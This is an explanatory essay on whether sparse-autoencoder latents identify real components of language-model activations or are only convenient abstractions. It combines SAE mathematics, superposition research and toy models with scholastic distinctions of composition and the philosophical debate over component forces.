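# Are sparse-autoencoder features real parts of neural activations or abstractions?

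## How a sparse autoencoder decomposes an activation

A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence, through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers from what came before. The list that one layer computes for one input is called an activation. Its individual numbers seldom mean anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, called the dictionary. Each direction belongs to one unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, which has a value on every input and "fires" when that value is above zero. Researchers use latents to describe what goes on inside language models, but they disagree on whether latents identify components that a model has or are only a convenient summary of its activity.

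In an early example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs on a very small language model and found a latent that fires on Arabic script (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. The share rises to 98% where the latent's value is above 5 and falls to 25% where the latent barely fires.

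The Arabic-script latent stays at zero on several occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent fires in exactly those places. Another covers the first token of characters that span two tokens. The model may have several parts for Arabic script, or it may have one that the SAE has split, or the divisions between these latents may correspond to nothing in the model. Bricken and colleagues asked the general question of whether models are composed of features, meaning units that belong to the network itself, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and they remained agnostic.

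### Activations and the residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of network whose layers all communicate through one shared vector per token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out how this works. The model first looks up a starting vector for the token, its embedding. Each layer then takes a linear projection of the current vector as its input, computes a result and adds that result back. The shared vector, which they call the residual stream, is therefore a running sum:

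x = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + … + output of the latest layer

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates are no more special than any other directions, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights of every layer to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Finding meaningful directions therefore requires a method other than inspecting the coordinates one by one.

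The residual stream already has one decomposition, and nobody doubts its terms, since the model computes each of them and adds them in order. An SAE splits the same vector into different terms, which researchers obtain by fitting the SAE after the model is trained. They can also fit an SAE to activations outside the residual stream. The Arabic latent, for example, came from a layer of 512 neurons inside the model's single block.

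### From the activation to the latents and back

The SAE works in two steps. In the first, the encoder computes the values of the latents from the activation x:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row for each latent. Multiplying a row by x gives a large number when x points in a similar direction to the row. The vector b_enc shifts each result up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list, z, is much longer than x. For example, the SAEs that *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) applies to the language model GPT-2 have about 32,000 latents for a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

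In the second step, the decoder turns z back into a vector of the original length:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the columns of W_dec, which make up the dictionary. Latents that are zero drop out of the sum, so a sparse z leaves only a few terms.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets so as to make the following loss small over a very large number of activations (8 billion in Bricken and colleagues' work), while the language model itself stays fixed:

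loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the real one. The penalty ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' values, and the researcher chooses its weight λ. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE without the penalty could reproduce activations without separating anything in them, while a very heavy penalty loses information. Neither term depends on what the language model does with x afterwards, so, as Bricken and colleagues pointed out, a latent could in principle reflect structure in the training text that plays no role in the model's computation.

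Many SAEs replace the penalty with a rule called TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises only the squared error. The researcher can then set the number of active latents (written k, or L0 when it is an average) directly. TopK also avoids the penalty's side effect of pulling all the latents' values towards zero.

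A two-dimensional example illustrates this. The dictionary has three unit vectors 120° apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder's rows are the same three vectors, with an offset of −0.2 for each latent, and the decoder has no offset. The activation is x = (2, 0.3).

1. Multiplying x by the three rows gives 2, −0.74 and −1.26.
2. The offset lowers these to 1.8, −0.94 and −1.46, and ReLU leaves z = (1.8, 0, 0).
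3. The decoder returns x̂ = 1.8 d₁ = (1.8, 0).
4. The remainder x − x̂ is (0.2, 0.3), with a squared length of 0.13.

With λ = 0.4 the penalty is 0.72 and the loss 0.85. An exact description of the same activation also exists, about 2.17 d₁ + 0.35 d₂. It leaves no remainder, but its penalty is 1.01, so the description with one latent and an error has the lower loss. At λ = 0.1 the order reverses, with 0.31 for the single latent and 0.25 for the exact pair. The activation has not changed, yet it comes out as one component or as two depending on a number that the researcher picked. (TopK with k = 1 and no offset would keep the first value at 2 instead of 1.8, and leave a remainder of (0, 0.3).)

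The remainder, e, is the reconstruction error, and a complete account of an activation must include it: x = x̂ + e. In practice e is not negligible. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. An older measure compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activation to zero, and the same SAE scores 98.2% on it. That score overstates the SAE's quality, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

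An SAE can reconstruct activations with very little error even if its dictionary doesn't list real parts of them. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one latent active at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering latents densely through the whole space. Such a dictionary would have no structure. The size of a dictionary also isn't a count of anything in the model. In their experiments, up to 90% of the latents stopped firing altogether without countermeasures, and 7% of those in the 16-million-latent SAE still did with them.

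### Neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Neurons were the obvious candidates for the parts of a network. A neuron is a single coordinate in a layer whose architecture gives coordinates a special role, for instance by applying ReLU to each one separately. Some neurons have a clear subject, but many respond to unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in Bricken and colleagues' language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

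SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the standard statement of the hypothesis. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, a reading along one picks up a little of the others. This interference is small if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present on any one input.

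*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, in which two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number h, equal to the first minus the second. A positive h means the first feature is present, and a negative h means the second is. This reading fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, that happens on one input in ten thousand, and a decoder with a ReLU recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best purely linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. Cancellation also affects the three directions in the worked example. Equal amounts of all three sum to (0, 0), so no decoder can tell that activation from one with no features present.

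Elhage, Hume and colleagues also showed that training produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to store five synthetic features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. The researchers had put the features into these toy networks themselves, and they call it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones.

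Polysemantic neurons alone do not show that a real network has hidden features behind them, because such neurons can arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles, each represented by one neuron. If the pair is rotated by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, although the feature directions are still at right angles. Bricken and colleagues give another example, a single on-off neuron in a world with four mutually exclusive cases. The prediction loss is about 0.7 if the neuron fires on two unrelated cases and 0.8 if it fires on only one, so training favours firing on two.

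If the hypothesis holds, an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions, and a method that finds sparse sums might recover them. On this reasoning, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of 512 neurons, and closely studied the one with 4,096 latents. The direction of its Arabic latent was spread over many neurons, 27 of them with a coefficient of at least 0.1, and the neuron that tracked the latent best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They passed over more powerful dictionary-learning methods partly because they worried that these might extract things from the activations that the network itself could not, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers. This concern matters most to someone looking for units the network can use, and Shi and colleagues note that later work adopted the argument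 without testing it.

A parallel paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), applied SAEs to the residual stream and scored how well short verbal explanations fitted the resulting directions. In the early layers, the SAE directions scored far above random directions, single coordinates and directions found by independent component analysis, an older method. By layer 4, independent component analysis had caught up, and in the final layer the SAE brought hardly any improvement.

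The method has since become a standard tool. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These SAEs use JumpReLU, a variant in which each latent has its own learned threshold. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 latents for most purposes, with 30 to 60 latents firing at a time. As an example, Google DeepMind (2025) showed a latent labeled "Online scams and fraudulent emails" firing on phrases such as "Nigerian Prince".

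### Two senses of "feature"

The word "feature" is regularly used both for the latent, which is a direction in a vector space, and for what a label like that names, which is something in emails. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate the two with a standard distinction from the philosophy of representation. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that does the representing, here a pattern in the activations. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as Arabic script or fraud.

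Even careful work conflates a feature's content with its vehicle, the thing in the network that carries that content. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature: any function of the input, a property of the input that humans can understand, and a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. All three define features by their content, but superposition is a claim about how vehicles are arranged.

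Whether features are real parts of activations is a question about vehicles, the parts of a network that carry content. A latent could faithfully track whether text is in Arabic script, which is a real property of text, even if the latent's direction matched no separate component of the model. A network may also have components whose content no human has a word for. Because a latent may not match a component, Shi and colleagues call the units of an SAE "latents" and keep "feature" for what the network has. They also warn that a method can read a feature's value accurately from an activation without having identified the feature's direction. Theorems guarantee a unique dictionary only under particular conditions.

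Two recurring patterns in trained dictionaries make it harder to match latents to vehicles. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one broad latent when researchers enlarge the dictionary. In feature absorption, a broad latent fails to fire on some cases it should cover because a narrower latent fires instead.

Researchers test whether a network uses a direction by intervening on it and observing how the output changes. Ablation removes a latent's contribution zᵢdᵢ from the activation and runs the rest of the network on the result. Steering adds the direction or holds the latent at a high value. Bricken and colleagues did both with the Arabic latent, and the effects matched its label. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* subtracts the contribution from the original activation rather than from the SAE's reconstruction, so that the latent's effect is not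 mixed up with the damage from losing the reconstruction error e.

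## Real and logical composition

A researcher can subtract a latent's contribution from any activation, but this doesn't show that the contribution was already a part of the activation, just as subtracting 3 from 10 doesn't show that 10 already had a part of size 3. Whether an activation has parts, and which ones, depends on what counts as a part. Medieval philosophers and their later followers developed a detailed vocabulary for this question. They distinguished real composition, in which a thing consists of constituents that are distinct in the thing itself, from logical composition, in which only a concept or definition consists of simpler ones.

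### Two things or two concepts

In the thirteenth century, Aquinas explained the contrast with the example of a human being in the third chapter of *On Being and Essence*. A human being consists of soul and body, which together constitute a "third thing" that is neither a soul nor a body. A human being is also, by definition, a rational animal. "Animal" gives the genus, or wider kind, and "rational" gives the difference, which distinguishes humans from other animals. Aquinas holds that the genus and difference constitute only a "third concept", not a third thing.

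He argues from what can truly be said of a whole. A man is not identical with any of his parts, so it is false to say that a man is his hand. It is true to say that a man is an animal, so "animal" can't name a part of him. It names the whole man but leaves open which kind of animal he is. "Rational" also names the whole man, by what is specific to his kind. Combining the two words makes the description more definite without adding anything to the man.

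Some words, such as Aquinas's example "body", can name either a part of a thing or a genus that covers the whole thing. If "body" means something that has three dimensions and nothing further, it names one part of a living animal, and the soul is another part. If it means anything with three dimensions, whatever else it may be, it is a genus that covers the whole animal. The label on a latent has the same ambiguity. "Arabic script" could name one item in an activation alongside others, or it could describe the whole activation as the kind that occurs on Arabic script. Several such descriptions could be true of one activation even if it doesn't contain several items.

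*On Being and Essence* thus allows one reality to make many descriptions true. *The types of composition in creatures distinguished by Aquinas*, a lecture note, explains that a single form in a thing makes all its essential predicates true, from the most general to the most specific. The note also lists five ways in which Aquinas thought material things were composite, including matter with form and subject with accident, so one thing can have several real divisions. Klima, who translated Aquinas, adds in a footnote that one can divide a body into left and right halves or into top and bottom halves, and that all four halves are really there whether or not anyone distinguishes them. The fact that a thing can be divided in several ways doesn't show that its parts are unreal.

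### Real, virtual and formal distinctions

A thing has two real parts only if the two really differ, so the scholastics classified differences first. In *The Metaphysics of the School*, an account of the scholastic tradition, the nineteenth-century Jesuit Thomas Harper counts a distinction as real if it holds before anyone thinks about it, like the distinction between two trees. He also recognises a lesser real distinction between a thing and its mode, such as a man and his sitting posture. The man can lose the posture by standing up, but the posture cannot exist without him.

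Harper takes his practical signs of a real distinction from Francisco Suárez, a Spanish philosopher of the sixteenth century:

1. If two items can come apart in one and the same individual, they are really distinct, because nothing can come apart from itself.
2. If each can exist without the other, the distinction is of the greater kind.
3. If only one can exist without the other, the distinction is between a thing and its mode.

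Harper warns that the signs can leave a case undecided. Two items may be separable although nobody has ever come across them apart.

In a virtual distinction, the mind makes the distinction but has a basis for it in the thing. Harper's example is the human soul, which he takes to be single. This one soul is responsible for growth, sensation and thought, and one can truly describe it under any of these headings. The headings have a basis because they correspond to things that are separate elsewhere. Plants, for example, grow but do not feel, so the life of growth exists by itself in them. A thing's ability to produce several kinds of effect can also supply the basis. Without any basis, the distinction is purely logical. *Proposition LXVI* of the same work gives the example "Henry is Henry", in which the same concept occurs once as subject and once as predicate, and nothing in Henry corresponds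 to the difference.

If the distinction between two latents is virtual, both descriptions are true and informative, but the activation does not contain two items. Daniel Dennett also looks for a position between real parts and mere inventions in his account of real patterns.

John Duns Scotus, writing around 1300, thought that some distinctions fall between real and virtual ones. In a formal distinction, two aspects of one thing differ in the thing itself, before any mind considers it, although they can't exist separately. An example is the soul and its powers, such as the will. The soul never exists without them, yet being a soul is not the same as being a will. Wennemann, in *Duns Scotus's Entangled Doctrines of Univocity*, lists this among Scotus's most controversial positions.

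In *Ordinatio*, Duns Scotus distinguishes differences of mere grammar, such as "man" and "of man", from cases where someone thinks of two different objects in two acts of thought. Sometimes two things correspond to those objects, as with a man and a donkey, and sometimes only one does, as with "colour" and "dispersive", the genus and difference in a medieval definition of white.

The later Scotists in Reformed Books Online's *Mastri and Belluto Formal Distinction* (2024) defend this position against readers who wanted to reduce it to a virtual distinction, which has a basis in the thing but is completed by the intellect. The Scotists reply that the distinction is complete before the intellect does anything. William of Ockham rejected the middle category because he held that items which differ in reality are different things.

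### Why genus and difference are not parts

Harper considers whether genus and difference are real parts of a thing. In *Proposition LXI* he answers the objection that every species is composed of a genus and a difference, that this composition is real, and that its parts must therefore be really distinct, not just virtually distinct. Harper accepts that real composition requires really distinct parts, but he denies that genus and difference form a real composition, because in a human being the same reality is both animal and rational. The composition is conceptual, with a real foundation. A horse is an animal without being rational, and an angel (in Harper's theology) is rational without being an animal. Animality and rationality are therefore distinct considered in themselves, though not in a human being.

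A second objection, from language, is that if being an animal and being rational were one reality in a human being, "animality is rationality" should be true, and it is plainly false. Harper replies that when we use abstract nouns, we consider each item apart from any object in which the two are one, and considered that way they do differ. The corresponding statement about a particular rational animal is true. A third objection is that if a man is an animal and a dog is an animal, the man must be the dog. The reply is that they are not one and the same animal and only resemble each other in being animals.

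Latents are often treated as components because they can fire separately, and these replies apply to that reasoning. Suppose one latent fires on French text, another on legal text, and both on a French contract. As with the horse and the angel, their separate firing on other inputs shows that the two contents can occur apart, but not that the activation for the contract has two parts. That activation could be a single state that resembles the others in two respects. Suárez's first sign requires the items to separate within the same individual, and statistics over many inputs do not show this.

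Someone who believes in real components can answer that the activation's resemblance to both French and legal-text activations needs an explanation. The simplest may be that the network has separate mechanisms for French and legal text, and that each added its direction to this activation. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on how the activation was produced rather than on which latents fire.

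The scholastics also held that in all real composition the parts come before the composite, "if not in order of time certainly in order of nature" (*Proposition XVI*). The composite depends on its parts in a way that they do not depend on it. Genus and difference fail this condition, because no animal first exists as an animal of no particular kind and then receives rationality.

Harper uses the principle to argue that a thing's existence is not a part added to its essence, because a thing must exist before anything can be added to it. According to *The types of composition in creatures distinguished by Aquinas*, Aquinas held that essence and existence are really distinct in creatures. So Harper and Aquinas disagreed about this case even though they shared nearly all their terms.

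### Properties as parts

Aquinas and Harper both treat "rational" as a description of the whole. *Logical Parts* (Paul 2002) argues that properties are parts. Paul begins with a red chair, which has parts that each occupy a smaller region than the chair does. She then extends mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, to count the chair's properties as parts too. On her view, mereological bundle theory, an object is the whole made up of its properties. The paper applies this idea to old puzzles, such as how an object persists through time and how a statue relates to the material it is made of.

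Paul's view is about real composition, although her term "logical part" misleadingly suggests logical composition. As *The Concreteness of Objects* explains, her logical parts are neither spatial nor temporal. She takes them to be parts of the chair, not merely of someone's concept of it.

Peter Simons objected to bundle theories on the grounds that someone who takes an airplane apart will not find its weight among the pieces. *The Concreteness of Objects* replies that this assumes all parts are spatial. *The bundle theory for simple particular* instead holds that parts belong to the same category as their whole, so the parts of a particular object are particular objects. Its properties are only "constituents", which need not share its category, just as the members of a set need not be sets.

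Other objections concern what the theory implies. *L.A. Paul's logical parts* points out that if any two items make up a whole, then roundness and squareness do, and that whole would be both round and square. *Mereological bundle theory and the identity of indiscernibles* (Shiver 2014) argues that the theory rules out two objects with exactly the same properties. A universe containing only two identical spheres seems to be a counterexample, though Shiver thinks the theory can explain it.

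Paul's view, if correct, removes one reason to doubt that latents are parts of an activation, which is that they occupy no separate place in it. But the view doesn't single out the directions in an SAE's dictionary. An activation has some length along every direction in its space, and each of these lengths is a property of the activation. Unless the theory restricts which properties count as parts, a randomly chosen direction supplies a part just as well as the Arabic direction does. The rival view, that parts share the category of their whole, doesn't single out the dictionary's directions either. Each term zᵢdᵢ is a vector, like the activation, but so is every term in any other decomposition of it.

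### The many ways to divide one vector

The vector (1, 1) equals (1, 0) + (0, 1). It also equals (3, 0) + (−2, 1), and in general (a, b) + (1 − a, 1 − b) for any numbers a and b. Nothing about the vector makes one of these infinitely many sums the correct one.

Requiring the terms to be at right angles doesn't help. For any angle θ, take the perpendicular unit vectors u = (cos θ, sin θ) and v = (−sin θ, cos θ). Then

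(1, 1) = (cos θ + sin θ) u + (cos θ − sin θ) v

At θ = 0 this is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). At 45° the second term is zero, leaving a single term of length 1.41. Other angles give different terms.

Fixing the directions in advance makes the description unique only if there are few of them. Two directions that are not parallel allow exactly one description of (1, 1). An SAE's dictionary is normally too large for this, so even a fixed dictionary does not determine the coefficients. In the earlier example of three directions 120° apart, (1, 1) is about 1.58 d₁ + 1.15 d₂. Since d₁ + d₂ + d₃ is zero, adding the same amount to all three coefficients does not change the result, so 2.58 d₁ + 2.15 d₂ + 1 d₃ is the same vector.

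Sparsity favours the first description because it has two terms instead of three. But if the researcher can also choose the directions, the sparsest description of any single activation has one term, which points along the activation itself. By that standard, no activation would have more than one part. Sparsity is informative only when one dictionary has to describe many activations. The activations and the researcher's conditions together then favour one dictionary over another, and the question of identifiability is whether they allow only one.

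Klima's footnote suggests a different reply, that all the decompositions might be real, just as the left and right halves of a body are as real as the top and bottom halves. The comparison is weak. Half of a body is smaller than the body and contains nothing from outside it, but a vector's terms have no such limit. For example, the terms in (1, 1) = (1000, 0) + (−999, 1) are hundreds of times as long as (1, 1). And if every decomposition were real, we would learn nothing about the network by finding that an SAE's decomposition was real.

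### The dispute over component forces

A similar question arises about forces in physics. Gravity pulls a falling apple down while air resistance pushes it up. Physicists represent each force by a vector and add the two to get the resultant, which determines the apple's acceleration. Philosophers of physics have argued about whether the two component forces exist in addition to the resultant, instead of it, or not at all.

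Nancy Cartwright argued in 1980 that when forces combine, only the resultant force exists. Wilson (2009), in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces*, quotes her claim that "Nature does not 'add' forces"; in her view, people add numbers when they calculate. In one of her examples, two equal forces pull a body in opposite directions. The body doesn't move, and she thought it absurd to say that it has travelled several feet left and several feet right.

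Creary replied in 1981 that the components are real and the resultant is a mathematical fiction. On his account, one law connects mass with a gravitational force, another connects charge with an electrical force, and a law of action gives the acceleration that all the forces produce together. When Cartwright reprinted her argument in 1983, she conceded that Creary might well be right about forces. Both still denied that two components and a resultant could all be present.

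Wilson thinks Cartwright reached the right conclusion by a bad argument. The example of the body that doesn't move shows at most that the *effects* of the components are not parts of the total effect, and it shows nothing about the forces themselves. Wilson argues instead that the resultant is enough to produce the acceleration, and so are the components together. If both exist and are distinct, every such acceleration has two complete causes, which is hard to believe. Wilson keeps the resultant because Newton's second law refers to a single force and because people feel a single force. Riders pinned to the wall of a fairground ride, for example, don't feel gravity and the outward push separately.

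Treating the components as parts of the resultant would avoid the double causation, but Wilson argues that they are not parts. A resultant that acts at a single point in a single instant has no spatial or temporal parts. A component can also be larger than the resultant and point in another direction. She agrees with Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1903 that the resultant is "a new term, as simple as its components". The same reasoning counts against treating zᵢdᵢ as a part of an activation merely because it is a term in a sum.

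In *The Composition of Forces*, Massin argues that component forces and their resultant are both real. By a "real" force he means one that exists independently of any representation of it and does not reduce to something other than forces. The gravity and air resistance acting on a falling apple have different sources, the earth and the air, and physicists explain them by different laws. Gravity acts at every point inside the apple, while air resistance acts only on its skin. Anyone who denies that these component forces exist must read "force" literally in Newton's second law but not in the law of gravitation. Massin avoids double causation by identifying the resultant with those component forces that do not counteract one another, so that it is not wholly distinct from the components.

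Massin also asks how much each force contributes. In his example, Tybalt pushes Romeo towards a cliff with a force of 20 newtons and Juliet pulls him back with 10. The resultant is 10 newtons towards the cliff. If each person's share is their force divided by the resultant, Tybalt's share is 20/10 and Juliet's is −10/10, and neither figure makes sense as a share. Massin concludes that Juliet's force makes a difference to Romeo's acceleration but does not contribute to it. The philosopher Elliott Sober holds that in Newtonian mechanics making a difference and contributing are equivalent.

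*On Component Forces in Physics* (2016) also defends components, on historical and operational grounds. *Disposition‐manifestations and Reference‐frames* (2009) uses different frames of reference to answer doubts about whether anyone can know them.

These writers all infer the component forces from evidence other than the resultant. The case for gravity and air resistance rests on the earth, the air, the separate laws governing the two forces and the separate places where they act. Someone who knew only the resultant could split it into components in infinitely many ways. On Massin's account, a force that doesn't accelerate a body can still compress or stretch it, so two equal and opposite forces differ from no force at all. When opposite vectors cancel in an activation, however, the result is the same as if neither were present.

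### Sums that a network carries out

The residual stream provides the kind of outside evidence that a vector alone lacks. Suppose a token's embedding is (3, 0) and the first layer adds (−2, 1), giving (1, 1). There are infinitely many ways to write (1, 1) as a sum, but this one is special because the network performed this addition. Cartwright's remark about nature therefore doesn't apply here.

The special status comes from how the vector was produced. A different network could have reached (1, 1) by adding (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a later layer had the same weights in both networks and received only the total, it would behave identically in both.

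A further question is whether the two terms survive as parts of the total. Wilson mentions the idea that component forces might fuse and cease to exist when they form the resultant. Harper similarly describes oxygen and hydrogen as producing a new substance when they unite. One reason to think the terms survive is that a later layer begins with a linear projection, and the projection of a sum is the sum of the projections. If a neuron reads only the first coordinate, it receives 3 from the embedding and −2 from the first layer, for a total of 1. But the same rule holds for every other way of splitting (1, 1), so it cannot show which split is real. Massin's puzzle about shares also returns, since the embedding supplies 300% of the neuron's input and the first layer −200%, so the puzzle arises even for sums whose terms nobody doubts.

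### Four tests

The philosophers above were writing about people, chairs and forces, so their criteria need some adjustment to apply to activations.

*Separability*, a test drawn from Suárez's signs, is whether one component of an activation can be removed while the rest remains and keeps its usual effects. Being able to subtract the component is not enough, because any vector can be subtracted. If the Arabic latent is separable, removing its contribution should disrupt how the model handles Arabic script and leave its other behaviour unchanged. Separability in only one direction, as might hold between a broad "parent" latent and a narrower "child", suggests the relation of a thing to its mode. As Harper's warning implies, failing to separate two components is weaker evidence than succeeding.

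The second test, *independence of the analyst*, follows from Harper's definition of a real distinction and Massin's definition of a real force. A division passes if it would exist even if nobody had trained an SAE. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether SAEs with different starting values, sizes and sparsity settings find the same directions. Agreement is good evidence that the division is independent, unless a shared feature of the method produced it. Disagreement is weaker evidence against real components than it may seem, because a thing can have several real divisions that cut across one another. Anyone who explains disagreement this way still has to find something in the network that corresponds to each division.

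*Priority to the whole* requires the activation to depend on its components. An SAE's encoder works in the opposite order, computing the latents from a finished activation. To pass the test, a latent needs support from elsewhere in the network, such as an earlier layer that writes the latent's direction into the residual stream. Harper's phrase "in order of nature" would also admit components that never exist separately before the activation, but it is hard to see what experiment could detect that kind of dependence.

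The last test, *a causal contribution of its own*, comes from the dispute over forces. On Wilson's reasoning, one could say that only the total activation has effects, since it is all that a later layer receives. This would exclude every component, including the outputs of layers. A more useful version of the test is whether some later part of the network responds to the component's direction in particular, across activations that differ in other ways. Ablation answers this only in part. A change in the output after an ablation shows that the removed vector made a difference, as Juliet's pull did to Romeo's acceleration, but this doesn't settle whether the vector made a causal contribution of its own.

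The cases already discussed fare differently on these tests:

| Case | Separability | Independence of the analyst | Priority to the whole | Causal contribution of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and rational in one human being, on Harper's view | No | Only the basis for the distinction | No | No; one soul does the work of both |
| Gravity and air resistance on an apple | Yes; the apple can fall in a vacuum | Disputed | Yes, if they exist | Disputed |
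| Layer outputs in the residual stream | Yes; one can leave a layer's output out of the sum | Yes | Yes | They affect later layers, but their shares are unclear |

If a latent passed all four tests, there would be as much reason to call it a real component as there is for a layer's output. If it tracked a real property of the text but failed the separability and priority tests, Harper's virtual distinction would describe it better. A division that was the same for every analyst, but whose members could not be separated, would be closest to Scotus's formal distinction.

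## The case that features are real components

On the realist view, a network builds each activation by adding up features, each with a direction that stays the same across inputs. The activation for an Arabic news report would contain a term for Arabic script, a term for news and perhaps a few dozen others, just as the residual stream contains the outputs of the layers. Training an SAE is then a search for directions the network already uses, and a good SAE finds them.

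In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues split this view into two claims. Decomposability means that one can describe an activation by features whose meaning doesn't depend on the values of other features. Linearity means that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. They also have the intuition that "cat" and "car" are features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" are only mixtures. Either pair could describe the same activations, but a realist thinks that only one matches how the network is organised.

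### The linear representation hypothesis

The argument for linearity starts with the neuron, which fires more strongly the better its input matches a fixed template. A layer therefore naturally produces varying amounts of a fixed direction. The next layer begins with a linear step, so a single neuron there can respond to one feature in particular. Reading a feature stored non-linearly would take several layers. Elhage and colleagues add that linear codes help a network generalise, since a weight learned for a direction also applies to new inputs that contain it.

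Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the linear representation hypothesis as an equation. For every text t,

x(t) = f₁(t)a₁ + f₂(t)a₂ + … + f_M(t)a_M

Here x(t) is the activation on text t, a₁ to a_M are fixed directions, and f₁(t) to f_M(t) are the values of M features on that text. A feature in this definition is any function that assigns a number to a text, such as whether the text is a question, so features exist even if no model does. The hypothesis is that the network's activations are sums of the terms fᵢ(t)aᵢ. Shi and colleagues state it with "approximately equal" instead, which allows a remainder.

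The equation holds exactly for any network if the directions are the coordinate axes and each "feature" is the network's value on one coordinate. The hypothesis is therefore substantial only with further requirements, mainly that few features are non-zero on any one text and that their values can be read back from the activation.

Garg and colleagues call a feature linearly accessible if multiplying the activation by some fixed vector, a probe, gives the feature's value to within a small error. The probe need not point in the feature's own direction. They illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose these have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap. The probe (1, −0.75) is at right angles to the happy direction and gives the cat value exactly, and (0, 1.25) does the same for happy. On the activation (2.6, 0.8), which is 2 cat + 1 happy, the probes give 2 and 1.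 A realist should therefore look for components in an SAE's decoder, whose directions add up to the activation, and treat the encoder's rows as probes.

The same paper works out how many dimensions a layer needs to store M features if at most K of them are active at once. If any method of reading the values back is allowed, a number proportional to K log(M/K) is enough. With linear probes, a number proportional to K² log M is enough, and not much less would do. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions needed with linear probes, rather than doubling them. In both cases M can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Adding an offset and a non-linear function after the probe, as an SAE's encoder does, hardly changes the linear-probe result. So a layer can store far more features than it has coordinates, and later layers could read them, but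 this does not show that trained networks store that many.

### Networks whose features are known

In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* gave realists a set of networks in which the features were known. Each input was itself a list f of feature values, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network multiplied this list by a matrix W to get a shorter vector h, and then tried to rebuild the list:

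h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Anyone can read these directions off the trained weights without an SAE.

Without the ReLU, the network stored only as many features as it had dimensions. The ReLU removes negative interference, so storing an extra feature can be worth the occasional error when several features are active. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), a later study of the same model, treats these errors as distortion traded for capacity.

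Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on 400 features with 30 dimensions to store them in. The features formed small groups, each at right angles to the others, such as opposite pairs sharing one dimension, triangles sharing two and tetrahedra sharing three. The researchers thought some of this regularity was probably specific to their toy networks.

Another experiment showed that networks can compute with features stored this way. The network had to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, using 40 neurons. The direct solution takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network learned to use some neurons for several features each and still gave useful approximations. The researchers therefore suggested that real networks may be noisy simulations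 of larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, a realist can define a component as the output of one neuron in the larger network, compressed into the smaller one.

The features stored in the simple network h = Wf pass the four tests for real components. One can set a single fᵢ to zero without changing the other terms. The columns of W exist whether or not anyone trains an SAE. The network computes h by adding the columns, each scaled by its fᵢ, so h depends on these terms. The network's i-th output depends specifically on the component of h along the i-th column.

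But Elhage and colleagues chose the features, made them sparse, connected them to h by a single linear step, and trained the network to reconstruct them. A language model receives tokens rather than a list of features, and it is trained to predict the next token. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that they could study the toy networks because "we do know what the features are", and that no such ground truth exists for ordinary models. Their results show that training can produce real components in superposition, but not whether it does so in language models.

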